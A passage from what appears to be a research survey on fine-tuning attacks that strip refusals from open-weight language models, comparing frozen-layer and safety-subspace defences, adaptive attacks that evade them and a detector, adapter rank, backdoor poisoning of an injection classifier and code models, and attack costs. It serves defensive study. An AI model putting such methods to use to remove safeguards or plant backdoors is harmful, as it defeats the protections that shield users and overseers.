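Lee and colleagues looked for the transition depth again in the models they had attacked with frozen layers. On Llama, freezing layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15. Freezing layers 0 to 17, which covered the original transition, moved it to layer 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to layer 29 or 30. They tested one frozen boundary on each of the other five models, and the transition moved to a layer two to nine layers above that boundary.

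In the unrestricted attack, the upper layers also changed, but the model still refused when it received healthy activations from layer 15. When the lower layers were frozen, changes to the upper layers were enough for the attack to succeed. Training had probably relied on the lower layers before because changing them was the easiest way to reduce the loss. In the most restricted version of the Llama experiment, the total size of the weight update fell to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, but the average change to each matrix that the attacker could still train rose to 157%.

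When the attack could train only the last layer, refusal rates ended at 0–13% on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, but at 66–73% on OLMo-2-7B and 90–96% on OLMo-2-13B. The attacker still gained little on Qwen, because Llama Guard classified at most 3% of the answers as unsafe. The result also depended on which layers were trainable. When the attack could train only the first four, refusal rates fell to 0–32% on all six models, and Llama Guard classified 50–95% of the answers as unsafe.

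These experiments also tested another group's defence, which freezes a band of middle layers. On the four models for which that group had identified a band, refusal fell from more than 92% before the attack to 0–19% after it. None of the four did clearly better than a control with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere. The original evaluation used ordinary instruction data and backdoor data (which teaches a model to misbehave on a trigger), so it did not cover an attacker who trains directly on harmful answers.

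Lee and colleagues used one harmful dataset, one training objective and at most 100 examples. Only the Llama model has results for a full range of frozen boundaries. More data would presumably make freezing look worse.

### Why protecting a few directions isn't enough

The argument for protecting the safety subspace assumes that safety training works through a few directions and that an attacker has to change those directions to remove refusals. LoX and the ablation tests support the first assumption for refusals. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, and the freezing results are evidence against it.

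Fine-tuning can change how the rest of a model responds to a frozen layer. Suppose an early layer writes a score of 3 when a request is harmful, and a later layer starts a refusal when the score is above 1. Freezing the early layer keeps the score at 3, but an attacker can train the later layer to start a refusal only when the score is above 5, and the model then answers.

Protecting six output directions in a 4096 by 4096 matrix leaves 4,090 free, so more than 99.8% of the possible changes to the matrix remain available. Most of those changes won't remove refusals, but the attacker needs only one that does, as long as training can find it.

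A probe can show that information is present, and ablation can show that the current model needs a direction to refuse. Restoring a layer can show that the later layers still work when they receive healthy activations. Only a new attack against the frozen layers or protected directions can show whether the protection limits the attacker.

### Repairs that use the safety subspace

A developer can use the subspace before releasing a model. In LoX, Perin and colleagues strengthen the top directions of the safety change:

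W_LoX = W_aligned + α Proj_k(ΔW_safe)

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six strongest directions become 2.25 times as strong as they were after safety training. This needs no further training, and because it changes the released weights, it also applies to attackers who download them.

On the most heavily safety-trained Llama model tested, fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, gave an attack success rate of 52% without LoX and 7% with it. Fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples gave 63% without LoX and 9% with it. Ten examples that train the model to be "absolutely obedient" gave 84% without LoX and 42% with it, but the three runs with LoX ranged from 12% to 77%. On the Llama model with the least safety training, LoX raised the success rate of the ten-example attack from 69% to 81%. LoX made almost no difference on Mistral after fine-tuning on Alpaca, another harmless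 dataset.

Strengthening the directions further eventually made the model produce nonsense. Even the chosen setting lowered its helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5 before any fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues varied the learning rate and length of training only in their tests with harmless data, and LoX gave no benefit when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics at the highest learning rate. The 9% for deliberately harmful data comes from a single training setting, so a determined attacker might do much better.

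Other repairs work only if a provider controls the fine-tuning or the resulting model. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) computes V = W_aligned − W_base for each matrix and replaces the adapter's update with CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. It does this only in layers where the original and projected updates differ by more than a threshold. C is a fast approximation of a projection. It scales each output direction by an amount that depends on how strongly safety training changed that direction, so it can shrink the update as well as redirect it.

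When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 purely harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 95.8% to 3.0%, the rate before the attack. But a provider could get the same protection by discarding the adapter. A better test mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. In that test, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summarisation score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might be able to get around it.

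Safe LoRA steers the adapter's update towards the directions that safety training changed. SaLoRA does almost the reverse, keeping the adapter's output away from the directions that are active on harmful prompts. It finds these by running about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and collecting the 32 main directions of each layer's outputs in a matrix U. A fixed module, I − UUᵀ, then removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds. The two methods measure their directions differently, so they don't contradict each other outright, but they show that the term "safety subspace" only loosely constrains how a defence works.

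The main experiments in *SaLoRA* used only harmless training data. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca with a rank-16 adapter, 23.7% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe with ordinary LoRA, compared with 3.5% with SaLoRA.

CSULoRA takes a softer approach. It builds projections for both the input and output sides of V and splits the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether each side lies inside the estimated subspace. The block that lies inside on both sides stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

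1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref)

where E_b is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and E_ref is the energy of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. If the aligned block has 10% of the energy and one other block has the remaining 90%, that other block shrinks to a seventh of its size.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared these repairs on 20,000 training examples, 1,000 of them unsafe. The table shows the attack success rate and, in brackets, the score on an instruction-following test, both in per cent.

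| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 (73.6) | 2.5 (76.5) |
| LoRA without repair | 60.6 (83.0) | 48.9 (84.4) |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 (80.9) | 4.0 (85.1) |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 (81.6) | 54.6 (85.0) |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 (79.2) | 1.4 (85.8) |

SaLoRA, which did well on harmless data, did little here and was worse than no repair on Gemma. Safe LoRA worked on one model and failed on the other with the same threshold. CSULoRA did best on both, but its evaluation used one random seed, counted refusals by matching phrases and did not include an attacker who knew the method. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also found that a defence's success depends on both the model's architecture and its earlier safety training.

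### Repairs against an attacker who adapts

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler repair against attackers who did know about it. They deleted the two strongest singular directions from each matrix's update. On four models, after short training of only the attention matrices, this restored refusal to 76–100%, while deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the repair weakened when the attack became slightly more thorough, even though the changes weren't designed to defeat it. It recovered 99% of the original refusals when the adapter covered only the attention matrices, 74% when it also covered the feed-forward matrices, and 35% when training also lasted almost three times as long.

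They then added a penalty for concentrating the update in its strongest direction. The two strongest directions contained about 60% of the update's energy in an ordinary attack and 15% in this one, so deleting them removed much less of the update. After the repair, the refusal rate was 0%, and Llama Guard classified 94–98% of the answers as unsafe.

In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues applied a projection in the style of Safe LoRA to every matrix, and it held up better. It restored refusal to 80–96% after ordinary attacks and to 92–98% after attacks designed to survive the deletion of the top directions. It left only 8–17% of the update's size, though, so they also tried shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction. Projection did clearly better than shrinking against the ordinary attacks but only equally well against the others, so in those cases the repair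 may have worked only because it removed most of the update. A provider who removed that much of a customer's adapter would probably lose much of what the customer wanted it to learn. Neither type of attack was designed to defeat the projection itself.

A provider could also try to detect the updates that a repair will miss. Lee and colleagues trained 75 harmless adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, measured how evenly each adapter's update was spread over its directions, and set an alarm that 4% of them triggered. The alarm caught only three of the 14 attacks on which deleting the top two directions had failed, and all three had deliberately spread their updates. Ten of the eleven it missed were ordinary attacks, whose updates were no more evenly spread than those of harmless adapters.

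## How adapter rank limits what can be changed

Lee and colleagues used rank-16 adapters for their attacks, and a fine-tuning service could refuse to train adapters that large. Whether a lower cap would stop such attacks depends on how much a small adapter can learn. A rank-1 update is enough to cancel one direction in a matrix. But an attacker who works through training data also needs the adapter to store what it learns from the data, and its rank determines how many parameters it has for that.

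### Rank as storage

Thinking Machines treats an adapter as able to store only a limited amount of information. It relies on work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained networks on synthetic data containing a known amount of information and found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter.

The loss can be used to measure the information in an ordinary dataset. If the model gives the next token probability p, recording that token takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p is 1/2, three bits if p is 1/8, and almost nothing if the model was nearly certain. The total over the first pass through the data is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. According to Thinking Machines, this is usually about 1 bit per token.

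An adapter that covers every weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters per unit of rank.

| Rank | Parameters | Tokens the adapter could memorise (2 bits per parameter, 1 bit per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 6 million |
| 8 | 24 million | 48 million |
| 16 | 48 million | 96 million |
| 128 | 384 million | 768 million |

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Few people who fine-tune a model want it to memorise the data word for word, so the useful content of a dataset is smaller than its bit count. But the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from networks trained for a very long time on artificial data, and a real adapter may run out of capacity much earlier. Thinking Machines says it is an open question how much capacity supervised fine-tuning needs.

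### Where small adapters fall behind

Thinking Machines tested whether rank limits learning in practice by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and comparing them with full fine-tuning. Each run made one pass through the data, which were Tulu 3, a set of instruction-following examples, and part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. The researchers tried a range of learning rates at every rank and plotted the lowest loss that any of them gave at each step, so a small adapter should not look worse merely because its learning rate was wrong.

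With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps reduced it by about the same amount. Lower-rank adapters followed this line at first, then fell behind, and those with the lowest rank fell behind soonest. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. On a model with one billion weights, high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small gaps between the curves mean little.

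Thinking Machines measured the point at which each rank falls behind, but did not measure how much information any adapter held. Its explanation, that the adapter has run out of capacity, is an intuition inferred from the order in which the ranks fall behind.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found the same pattern when it trained models to write up clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to lag behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, for a total of about 30 million. By the estimate in the table, rank 4 could hold 24 million tokens, which is slightly too few, and rank 8 could hold well over 30 million. The agreement may be a coincidence, since parameters per unit of rank vary between models and clinical notes may carry more or less than 1 bit per token.

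### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a good answer carries information. Reinforcement learning gives the model much less to store. In the policy-gradient methods that Thinking Machines tested, the model writes an answer, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to write that answer again. The update is

G = S × Adv

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer and Adv is how far its score lies above or below the average for that question. S depends only on the model and on the answer it wrote. Everything the update reveals about which answers earn a reward therefore comes through the single number Adv. If Adv can take K values, that is at most log₂ K bits per answer, however large the model is.

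One of the experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which supplied 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has almost ten times as many parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned in almost the same way. Thinking Machines also predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million answers, but did not test this. The limit of about one bit per answer may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other algorithms could learn more from each answer.

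Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning service, says that small ranks are enough for reinforcement learning. If a service lets customers define their own reward, a cap on rank would probably do little to limit an attacker who rewards the model for answering harmful requests.

### Changing a behaviour and adding knowledge

By the same measure, teaching a model to stop refusing seems to need little capacity. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful examples with answers of 500 tokens each. Memorising all 50,000 tokens would take about 50,000 bits, less than a hundredth of what a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B might hold. The attacker needs even less if the knowledge is already in the weights, because the model then has to learn only to stop declining. The ablation experiments suggest that in many models, one direction controls most of the refusal behaviour.

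Adding knowledge that the developer filtered out of the pre-training data would take far more parameters. Because the model knows little about the subject, each token of the missing texts is likely to need more than the usual one bit. If the attacker collects 200 million tokens at 1.5 bits each, the adapter would have to store 300 million bits. At two bits per parameter, that would take 150 million parameters, or about rank 50 on Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who needs only a short set of facts could use a much lower rank.

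Thinking Machines measured the loss on instruction and reasoning data and the reward on mathematics problems, but it did not test refusals or a subject missing from the training data. The claim that a change of behaviour fits into rank 1, while a new subject may not, is therefore an inference from counting bits.

### Rank sweeps on safety behaviour

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tests the effect of rank more directly, by trying to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests without harming their reasoning. For the rank sweep, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on harmful requests paired with refusals, adapting only the feed-forward layers, for ten epochs at each rank. After every epoch they scored safety on the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and reasoning on competition mathematics and science questions.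 Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and mathematics, and close to the best between safety and science. The comparison uses successive checkpoints, so it does not show how much the results vary between seeds.

Full fine-tuning for the same purpose produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. An experimenter who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that a rank-1 adapter could not work. The number of directions in a successful update is therefore a poor guide to how many the task needs.

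Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified model in which both the original ability and the new task are linear regressions. An adapter can learn the new task well only if its rank is about as large as the task's dimension. Any rank beyond that damages the original ability, roughly in proportion to

(excess rank) / (dimension of the original ability)

On this account, reasoning has a high dimension and tolerates some excess. The theory predicts that adapters should lose their advantage when the ability being preserved is simpler, and they did when Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals to a model trained only to follow instructions. If removing refusals works like adding them, a low cap on rank could even help an attacker who has to keep the model useful, because it rules out the higher ranks, which do the most unnecessary damage.

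Rank made more difference in experiments that planted a new behaviour. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as benign or as injections, which are prompts that try to override a model's instructions. The training data held 546 ordinary prompts and 25 poisoned ones, which were injections that began with a secret phrase and were labelled "benign". The backdoor worked if the classifier labelled injections as benign when they began with the phrase.

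At rank 8, it worked on an average of 52.8% of 60 test injections across three seeds, with a range of 51.7% to 55.0%. At rank 32, it worked on all 60 with every seed. Lelle also reports 100% for rank 16, but took that figure from an earlier experiment that relied partly on a single seed. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 95 to 96% at all three ranks.

Lelle concludes that a lower rank limits an adapter's capacity to learn a backdoor but not its capacity to learn the task. This is hard to accept because the backdoor is such a short rule, and even a rank-8 adapter on this model has millions of parameters. Slower learning is a likelier explanation. Each run had 200 steps of 16 examples, so the adapter was trained on each poisoned prompt only five or six times, and Lelle varied only the rank.

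An attacker also seems to need only a few more poisoned prompts at a lower rank. In Lelle's tests at rank 16, the backdoor worked 56.1% of the time with 19 poisoned prompts, about the same as with 25 at rank 8. If success at rank 8 also rises steeply with the number of poisoned prompts, a few more would close the gap with rank 16, but 25 was the only nonzero number Lelle tested at rank 8.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues found a smaller effect over a wider range of ranks. In *Poison with Style* (2026), they trained code models to write insecure code whenever the code in the prompt followed a certain formatting style. They first taught the model to recognise styles from over 100,000 real scripts, then trained it on equal numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. For path traversal, a flaw that lets an outsider reach files a program should keep private, there were about 18,300 examples in total.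 On CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, the share of completions with this flaw on real-world code rose from 53.5% at rank 4 to 64.3% at rank 32. The paper gives no spread over seeds for these figures, so part of the difference may be chance. A real shortage of capacity is more plausible here than in Lelle's experiment, because the adapter had to learn from far more data.

### A kernel theory of why low rank resists backdoors

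Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, give a theoretical reason why rank might matter for poisoned data. They use the neural tangent kernel

K(x, x') = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x')

which is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output F for two inputs. If K is large, a training step on x also changes the output for x' a lot. In an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, K stays constant during training, so its value at the start describes the whole run.

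Suppose a layer receives h for the first input and h' for the second. Full fine-tuning of that layer contributes hᵀh' to the kernel, and an adapter contributes hᵀAᵀAh', so the two differ by

hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h'

The same AᵀA limits the adapter's first training step. Liang and colleagues show that, at the usual small starting values, the adapter's kernel is smaller than that of full fine-tuning and is unaffected by any part of the input outside the span of the r random directions in A.

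They argue that a low adapter rank should make a model more resistant to backdoors but more vulnerable to randomly flipped labels. A backdoor works only if the model learns to treat an input with the trigger differently from the same input without it, and the two are harder to separate when the adapter has fewer directions to work with. Flipped labels do damage when the model can't separate the mislabeled examples from the correct ones, which is also harder at low rank.

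Liang and colleagues tested both predictions on BERT-large, an older text model, using six yes-or-no classification tasks, and both held. Averaged over five runs, adapters resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning did, by up to 30% on some tasks, and raising the rank from 4 towards 512 weakened the resistance. With flipped labels, accuracy dropped sharply below a certain rank, such as 16 on a task about the sentiment of film reviews. But they used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank adapters than for high-rank ones and full fine-tuning, so they cannot attribute the whole difference to rank. The theory also wrongly predicted that the scale of A's starting values would affect resistance to flipped labels. It barely did, which they attribute to A changing during training.

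Lelle's backdoor experiments, like those of Liang and colleagues, used training data that was only partly poisoned. The results suggest that a provider could use a low rank to protect an honest customer whose dataset contains a few planted examples. They provide much less evidence about a customer who attacks the service, because that customer can make every example harmful and doesn't need the model to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

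### Too small, or only harder to train

A low-rank attack may fail because no update of that rank would work, or because training did not find one that does. Conangla Planes points out that a rank sweep cannot show which is the case, and derives bounds that do not depend on training for what each rank can express.

The bounds concern a single attention head, which scores the tokens it can attend to and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose somebody has found a large update Δ to the head's query matrix, one of the matrices that produce the scores. The bounds describe how closely the best update of rank r can reproduce the weights that Δ gives, on average over the inputs the head will see. Conangla Planes measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical.

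The answer depends on a reweighted version of Δ,

D = G^½ Δ Σ^½

where Σ describes which directions the inputs use and G describes which directions in the output change the scores. If D has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and so on, let T be the sum of the squares of all those after the first r. Under certain conditions on the inputs, the smallest possible error at rank r satisfies

c × min(T, √T) ≤ smallest error ≤ min(T/4, √(2T))

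where c is a constant that depends on the inputs and on the smallest attention weight.

Suppose the singular values of D are 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1. At rank 1, T is 1 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.05, and the upper bound on the error is 0.26. At rank 2, T is 0.05 and the upper bound is 0.0125. If the attacker can tolerate an error of 0.02, rank 2 is certainly enough, so a trained rank-2 adapter with a larger error failed because of its training.

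The lower bound is much weaker. With the constants Conangla Planes uses as an illustration, the two bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000. The lower bound at rank 1 in the example could then be as small as 0.00007, so it does not show that rank 1 is too low. The lower bound is weakest for long texts, where some attention weights are tiny.

Applying the bounds to attacks is harder still. They cover how a head distributes its attention, not the model's answers. The main theorem also assumes that the target differs from the original only in the query matrix, whereas full fine-tuning changes everything that feeds into the head. Finally, the bounds measure how well a low-rank update can imitate one successful attack, and a quite different low-rank update might remove the refusals just as well, so even a strong lower bound would not prove that every attack of that rank fails.

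A tester who has a successful high-rank attack can check whether rank r would have been enough by keeping only the r strongest directions of its update and measuring the harmfulness score again. If the attack still works, rank r was enough, and an attack that failed at that rank did so because of its training, not its rank. If the attack no longer works, the test is inconclusive, because training at rank r might have found a different update that works.

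The shape of the training curve can also help show whether rank is the limit. In Thinking Machines' sweep, a small adapter kept pace at first and then fell behind, which fits a shortage of capacity. An adapter that trails from the first steps more likely has a training problem. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* gives a similar routine for ordinary fine-tuning, testing the rank first, then whether the data cover the cases that matter, and then a tuned learning rate. It also warns that a model can reach nearly zero training loss and still fail where one wrong decision spoils the whole answer, so a low loss does not prove that an attack worked.

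### The same parameters in fewer layers

Restricting an adapter to some of a model's layers also reduces its parameter count, so a comparison can confuse the two effects. A matched-parameter control separates them by raising the rank in the remaining layers until the total is the same. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *AnchorRep*, on an adapter meant to defend Llama-3-8B against jailbreak prompts that attackers had developed on other models. The adapter is trained to make the model represent harmful prompts differently from another model, so that these jailbreaks transfer less well.

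About 1% of attacks succeeded against the defended model when its adapter had rank 32 on all 32 layers. When Wertheizer and colleagues kept rank 32 but adapted only some of the layers, between 12% and 44% succeeded, depending on the layers and the source of the attack. They then raised the rank to 128 on layers 12 to 19 alone, which made the adapter as large as the original (128 × 8 = 32 × 32). The success rate fell to 0.3%, compared with 1.1% for the full-network adapter. They conclude that the restricted adapters had failed because they had fewer parameters.

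The reported figures don't fully support lack of capacity as the explanation for the restricted adapters' poor results. An adapter on the nine middle layers did worse than one on the five middle layers, despite having nearly twice as many parameters, and also worse than an adapter on a single layer. The undefended model complied with only about 2.5% of the attacks by the automatic count, so the restricted adapters made the model less safe than no defence. They also cut its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 66% to between 3% and 30%. Lack of capacity would explain why a defence had no effect, but not why it made the model more compliant. The control does show that adapting eight layers can work as well as adapting 32 if the rank is raised to compensate.

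For attacks, rank and the choice of layers have to be considered together. A provider that restricts customers to a few layers but lets them choose the rank has not restricted the size of the update. Two adapters with the same number of parameters aren't necessarily equivalent either, as Thinking Machines' attention-only adapters showed. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got a better trade-off from adapting only one of the three feed-forward matrices than from adapting all three.

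### When a cap on rank is a real limit

None of these rank sweeps measured how well an attacker can remove a model's existing refusals. The indirect evidence suggests that capping the rank would hardly matter. A rank-1 adapter can hold far more information than a small harmful dataset contains, it was enough to install refusals in a 14-billion-weight model, and it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. A cap might still raise the number of examples or steps an attacker needs, as the lower rank seems to have done in Lelle's experiment, so it could help a provider that also limits both.

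A cap on rank is more likely to matter when the attacker has to teach the model a large body of new material, as with a hosted model whose developer filtered a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data. Its effect would depend on how much text the attacker needs. By the rough estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-8 adapter could store about 48 million tokens. The cap adds little if the provider already limits a customer to less training data than that. Otherwise it slows the attacker down, although Thinking Machines' curves suggest that learning would continue.

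The rank cap also has to cover repeated runs. If a service merges a finished adapter into the weights and lets the customer fine-tune the result, ten updates of rank 8 can add up to a change of rank 80.

Honest customers would lose little performance if adapter rank were capped at 8 or 16. In Baseten's tests, rank-8 adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning at every dataset size, up to 30,000 examples. An attacker with a harmful dataset of the same size would probably lose just as little.

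## How examples, steps and compute limit an attack

Capping adapter rank would probably slow attackers only a little, so a defender has to look to the training budget for a firmer limit. Researchers usually report that budget in training steps, which are easy to count but a poor guide to how much time or money an attack takes.

### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define how long a stated attack takes. Let D be the attacker's dataset and L_D(θ) the average loss over its examples for a model with weights θ. An attack protocol A fixes which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser, the learning rate at each step and the way the attacker draws batches. If θ_t are the weights after t steps, the recovery time is

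τ(θ; A, ε) = the smallest t for which E[L_D(θ_t)] ≤ ε

where ε is the loss threshold and E averages over the randomness in the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

Recovery time, the number of training steps an attack needs to bring the loss down to a threshold, depends on the attack as much as on the model. Rosati and colleagues consider a model with a single weight θ, one example with target y, and the loss ½(θ − y)². Each step of gradient descent with learning rate γ multiplies that loss by (1 − γ)². If the loss starts at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.005, recovery takes 22 steps at γ = 0.1 and 4 steps at γ = 0.5.

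The recovery time for a family of attacks is defined as the shortest time that any attack in the family achieves. A tester who tries one attack, or forty, therefore learns only an upper bound on that time. A run that stops at 3,000 steps without success shows that this attack takes more than 3,000 steps, but not how long the others take.

Recovery time estimated from a long run can also be too high. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, fine-tuned open-weight models on harmful data and saved 21 checkpoints during training. They warn that the early checkpoints do not show the least training an attacker would need, because the learning rate was still rising from zero during the first 337 steps. An attacker planning a short run would choose a learning-rate schedule suited to its length.

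A low loss on the attacker's own examples doesn't guarantee that the behaviour has returned in general. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights for 293 steps on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly, but only 60.0% of held-out questions. A tester can replace the loss threshold with a score on held-out requests and keep the rest of the definition. The tester can also add the utility constraint by counting only attacks that preserve general ability.

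### From examples to operations

The number of steps follows from three choices:

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples, three epochs and a batch size of 8, which gives 3,375 steps. None of these choices fixes the amount of arithmetic, which depends on how many tokens the model processes and how many weights it applies to each. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

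The 6 comes from the three multiplications and three additions per weight that full fine-tuning needs for every token. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses the same figure, or 8 when the training code recomputes activations to save memory.

An estimate of the attacker's compute has to include the prompt tokens, because the model processes them during training. Zloczower and colleagues measure training by the answer tokens on which they compute the loss, which is a sensible way to compare runs but leaves out the compute used on prompts.

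Take 1,350 examples of 500 tokens each, prompt and answer together, and a model with 8 billion weights. One epoch covers 675,000 tokens and takes

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 675,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

Processing 1,350 examples takes 1,350 steps at a batch size of 1, 169 steps at 8, and 22 steps at 64.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prices an hour on NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, at $14.208. If the chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is well below its peak, the epoch takes about five and a half minutes and costs $1.28. The table compares this with longer runs on the same model. The second row assumes that the examples in Zloczower and colleagues' attack average 200 tokens, and the third uses the 200 million tokens assumed earlier for a subject missing from the training data.

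| Training run, 8 billion weights | Tokens processed | Operations | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 examples, one epoch | 675,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 minutes | $1.28 |
| 9,000 examples, three epochs | 5.4 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 43 minutes | $10 |
| A missing subject, one epoch | 200 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 27 hours | $380 |
| Pre-training on one trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 133,000 hours | $1.9 million |

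Casper and colleagues put pre-training corpora at trillions of tokens, so the last row is a low estimate. Even by that estimate, pre-training processes about 1.5 million times as many tokens as the run with 1,350 examples, and the attacker starts from a model that somebody else has already pre-trained.

The formula gives only a rough estimate. Training an adapter takes about two-thirds of the operations it gives. Many large models, including gpt-oss, apply only a fraction of their weights to each token, and only those weights count. The formula also ignores memory, which can determine whether an attacker needs one chip or several. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that a model with 70 billion weights needs 70 to 80 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

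### What it costs to remove refusals

Lermen and colleagues attacked Llama 2-Chat, Meta's family of chat models, which was then among the best available for download. They trained adapters on synthetic harmful requests with compliant answers, using a single GPU and a budget of under $200 that included generating the data. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the attacked one refused 5. Its score on MMLU went from 62% to 63%. The attacked model also refused few requests about copyright, which the training data did not cover, so the examples had weakened refusal in general. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and did not check whether the answers would work.

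The latest figures are for much stronger models. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) spent about $5 on data and $4 on training to weaken refusals in gpt-oss-120b, and about $35 on all the adapters in their study. Kimi K2.5, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost more to attack. In an independent safety evaluation, one tester used less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work to cut its refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities, according to the blog post *Automated draft from LLL*.

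These costs don't show a trend, because the models differ in size, some of the figures include data, and only one includes labor. Still, removing refusals cost between roughly ten dollars and a few hundred dollars in every case.

That is consistent with the small numbers of harmful examples that Lee and colleagues used, from 5 to 100. Training on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 24 seconds per epoch at the speed assumed above and costs less than ten cents.

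Training a model to write insecure code can be just as cheap, because a model that can write working code already has most of the ability it needs. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reported on a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The attack took about an hour and cost under $100.

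### What it costs to add a capability

Making a model better at something dangerous is a different task. The most thorough public attempt was OpenAI's attack on its own model, gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss. Before its release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

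The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers do not report how much of such a budget their own runs used.

The first step was to reduce refusals through a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and after mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

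Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss to answer specialist biology questions while using a web browser. They used public and internal question sets, along with laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

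| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that papers leave out | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
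| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why unpublished protocols went wrong | Lower | Significantly higher |

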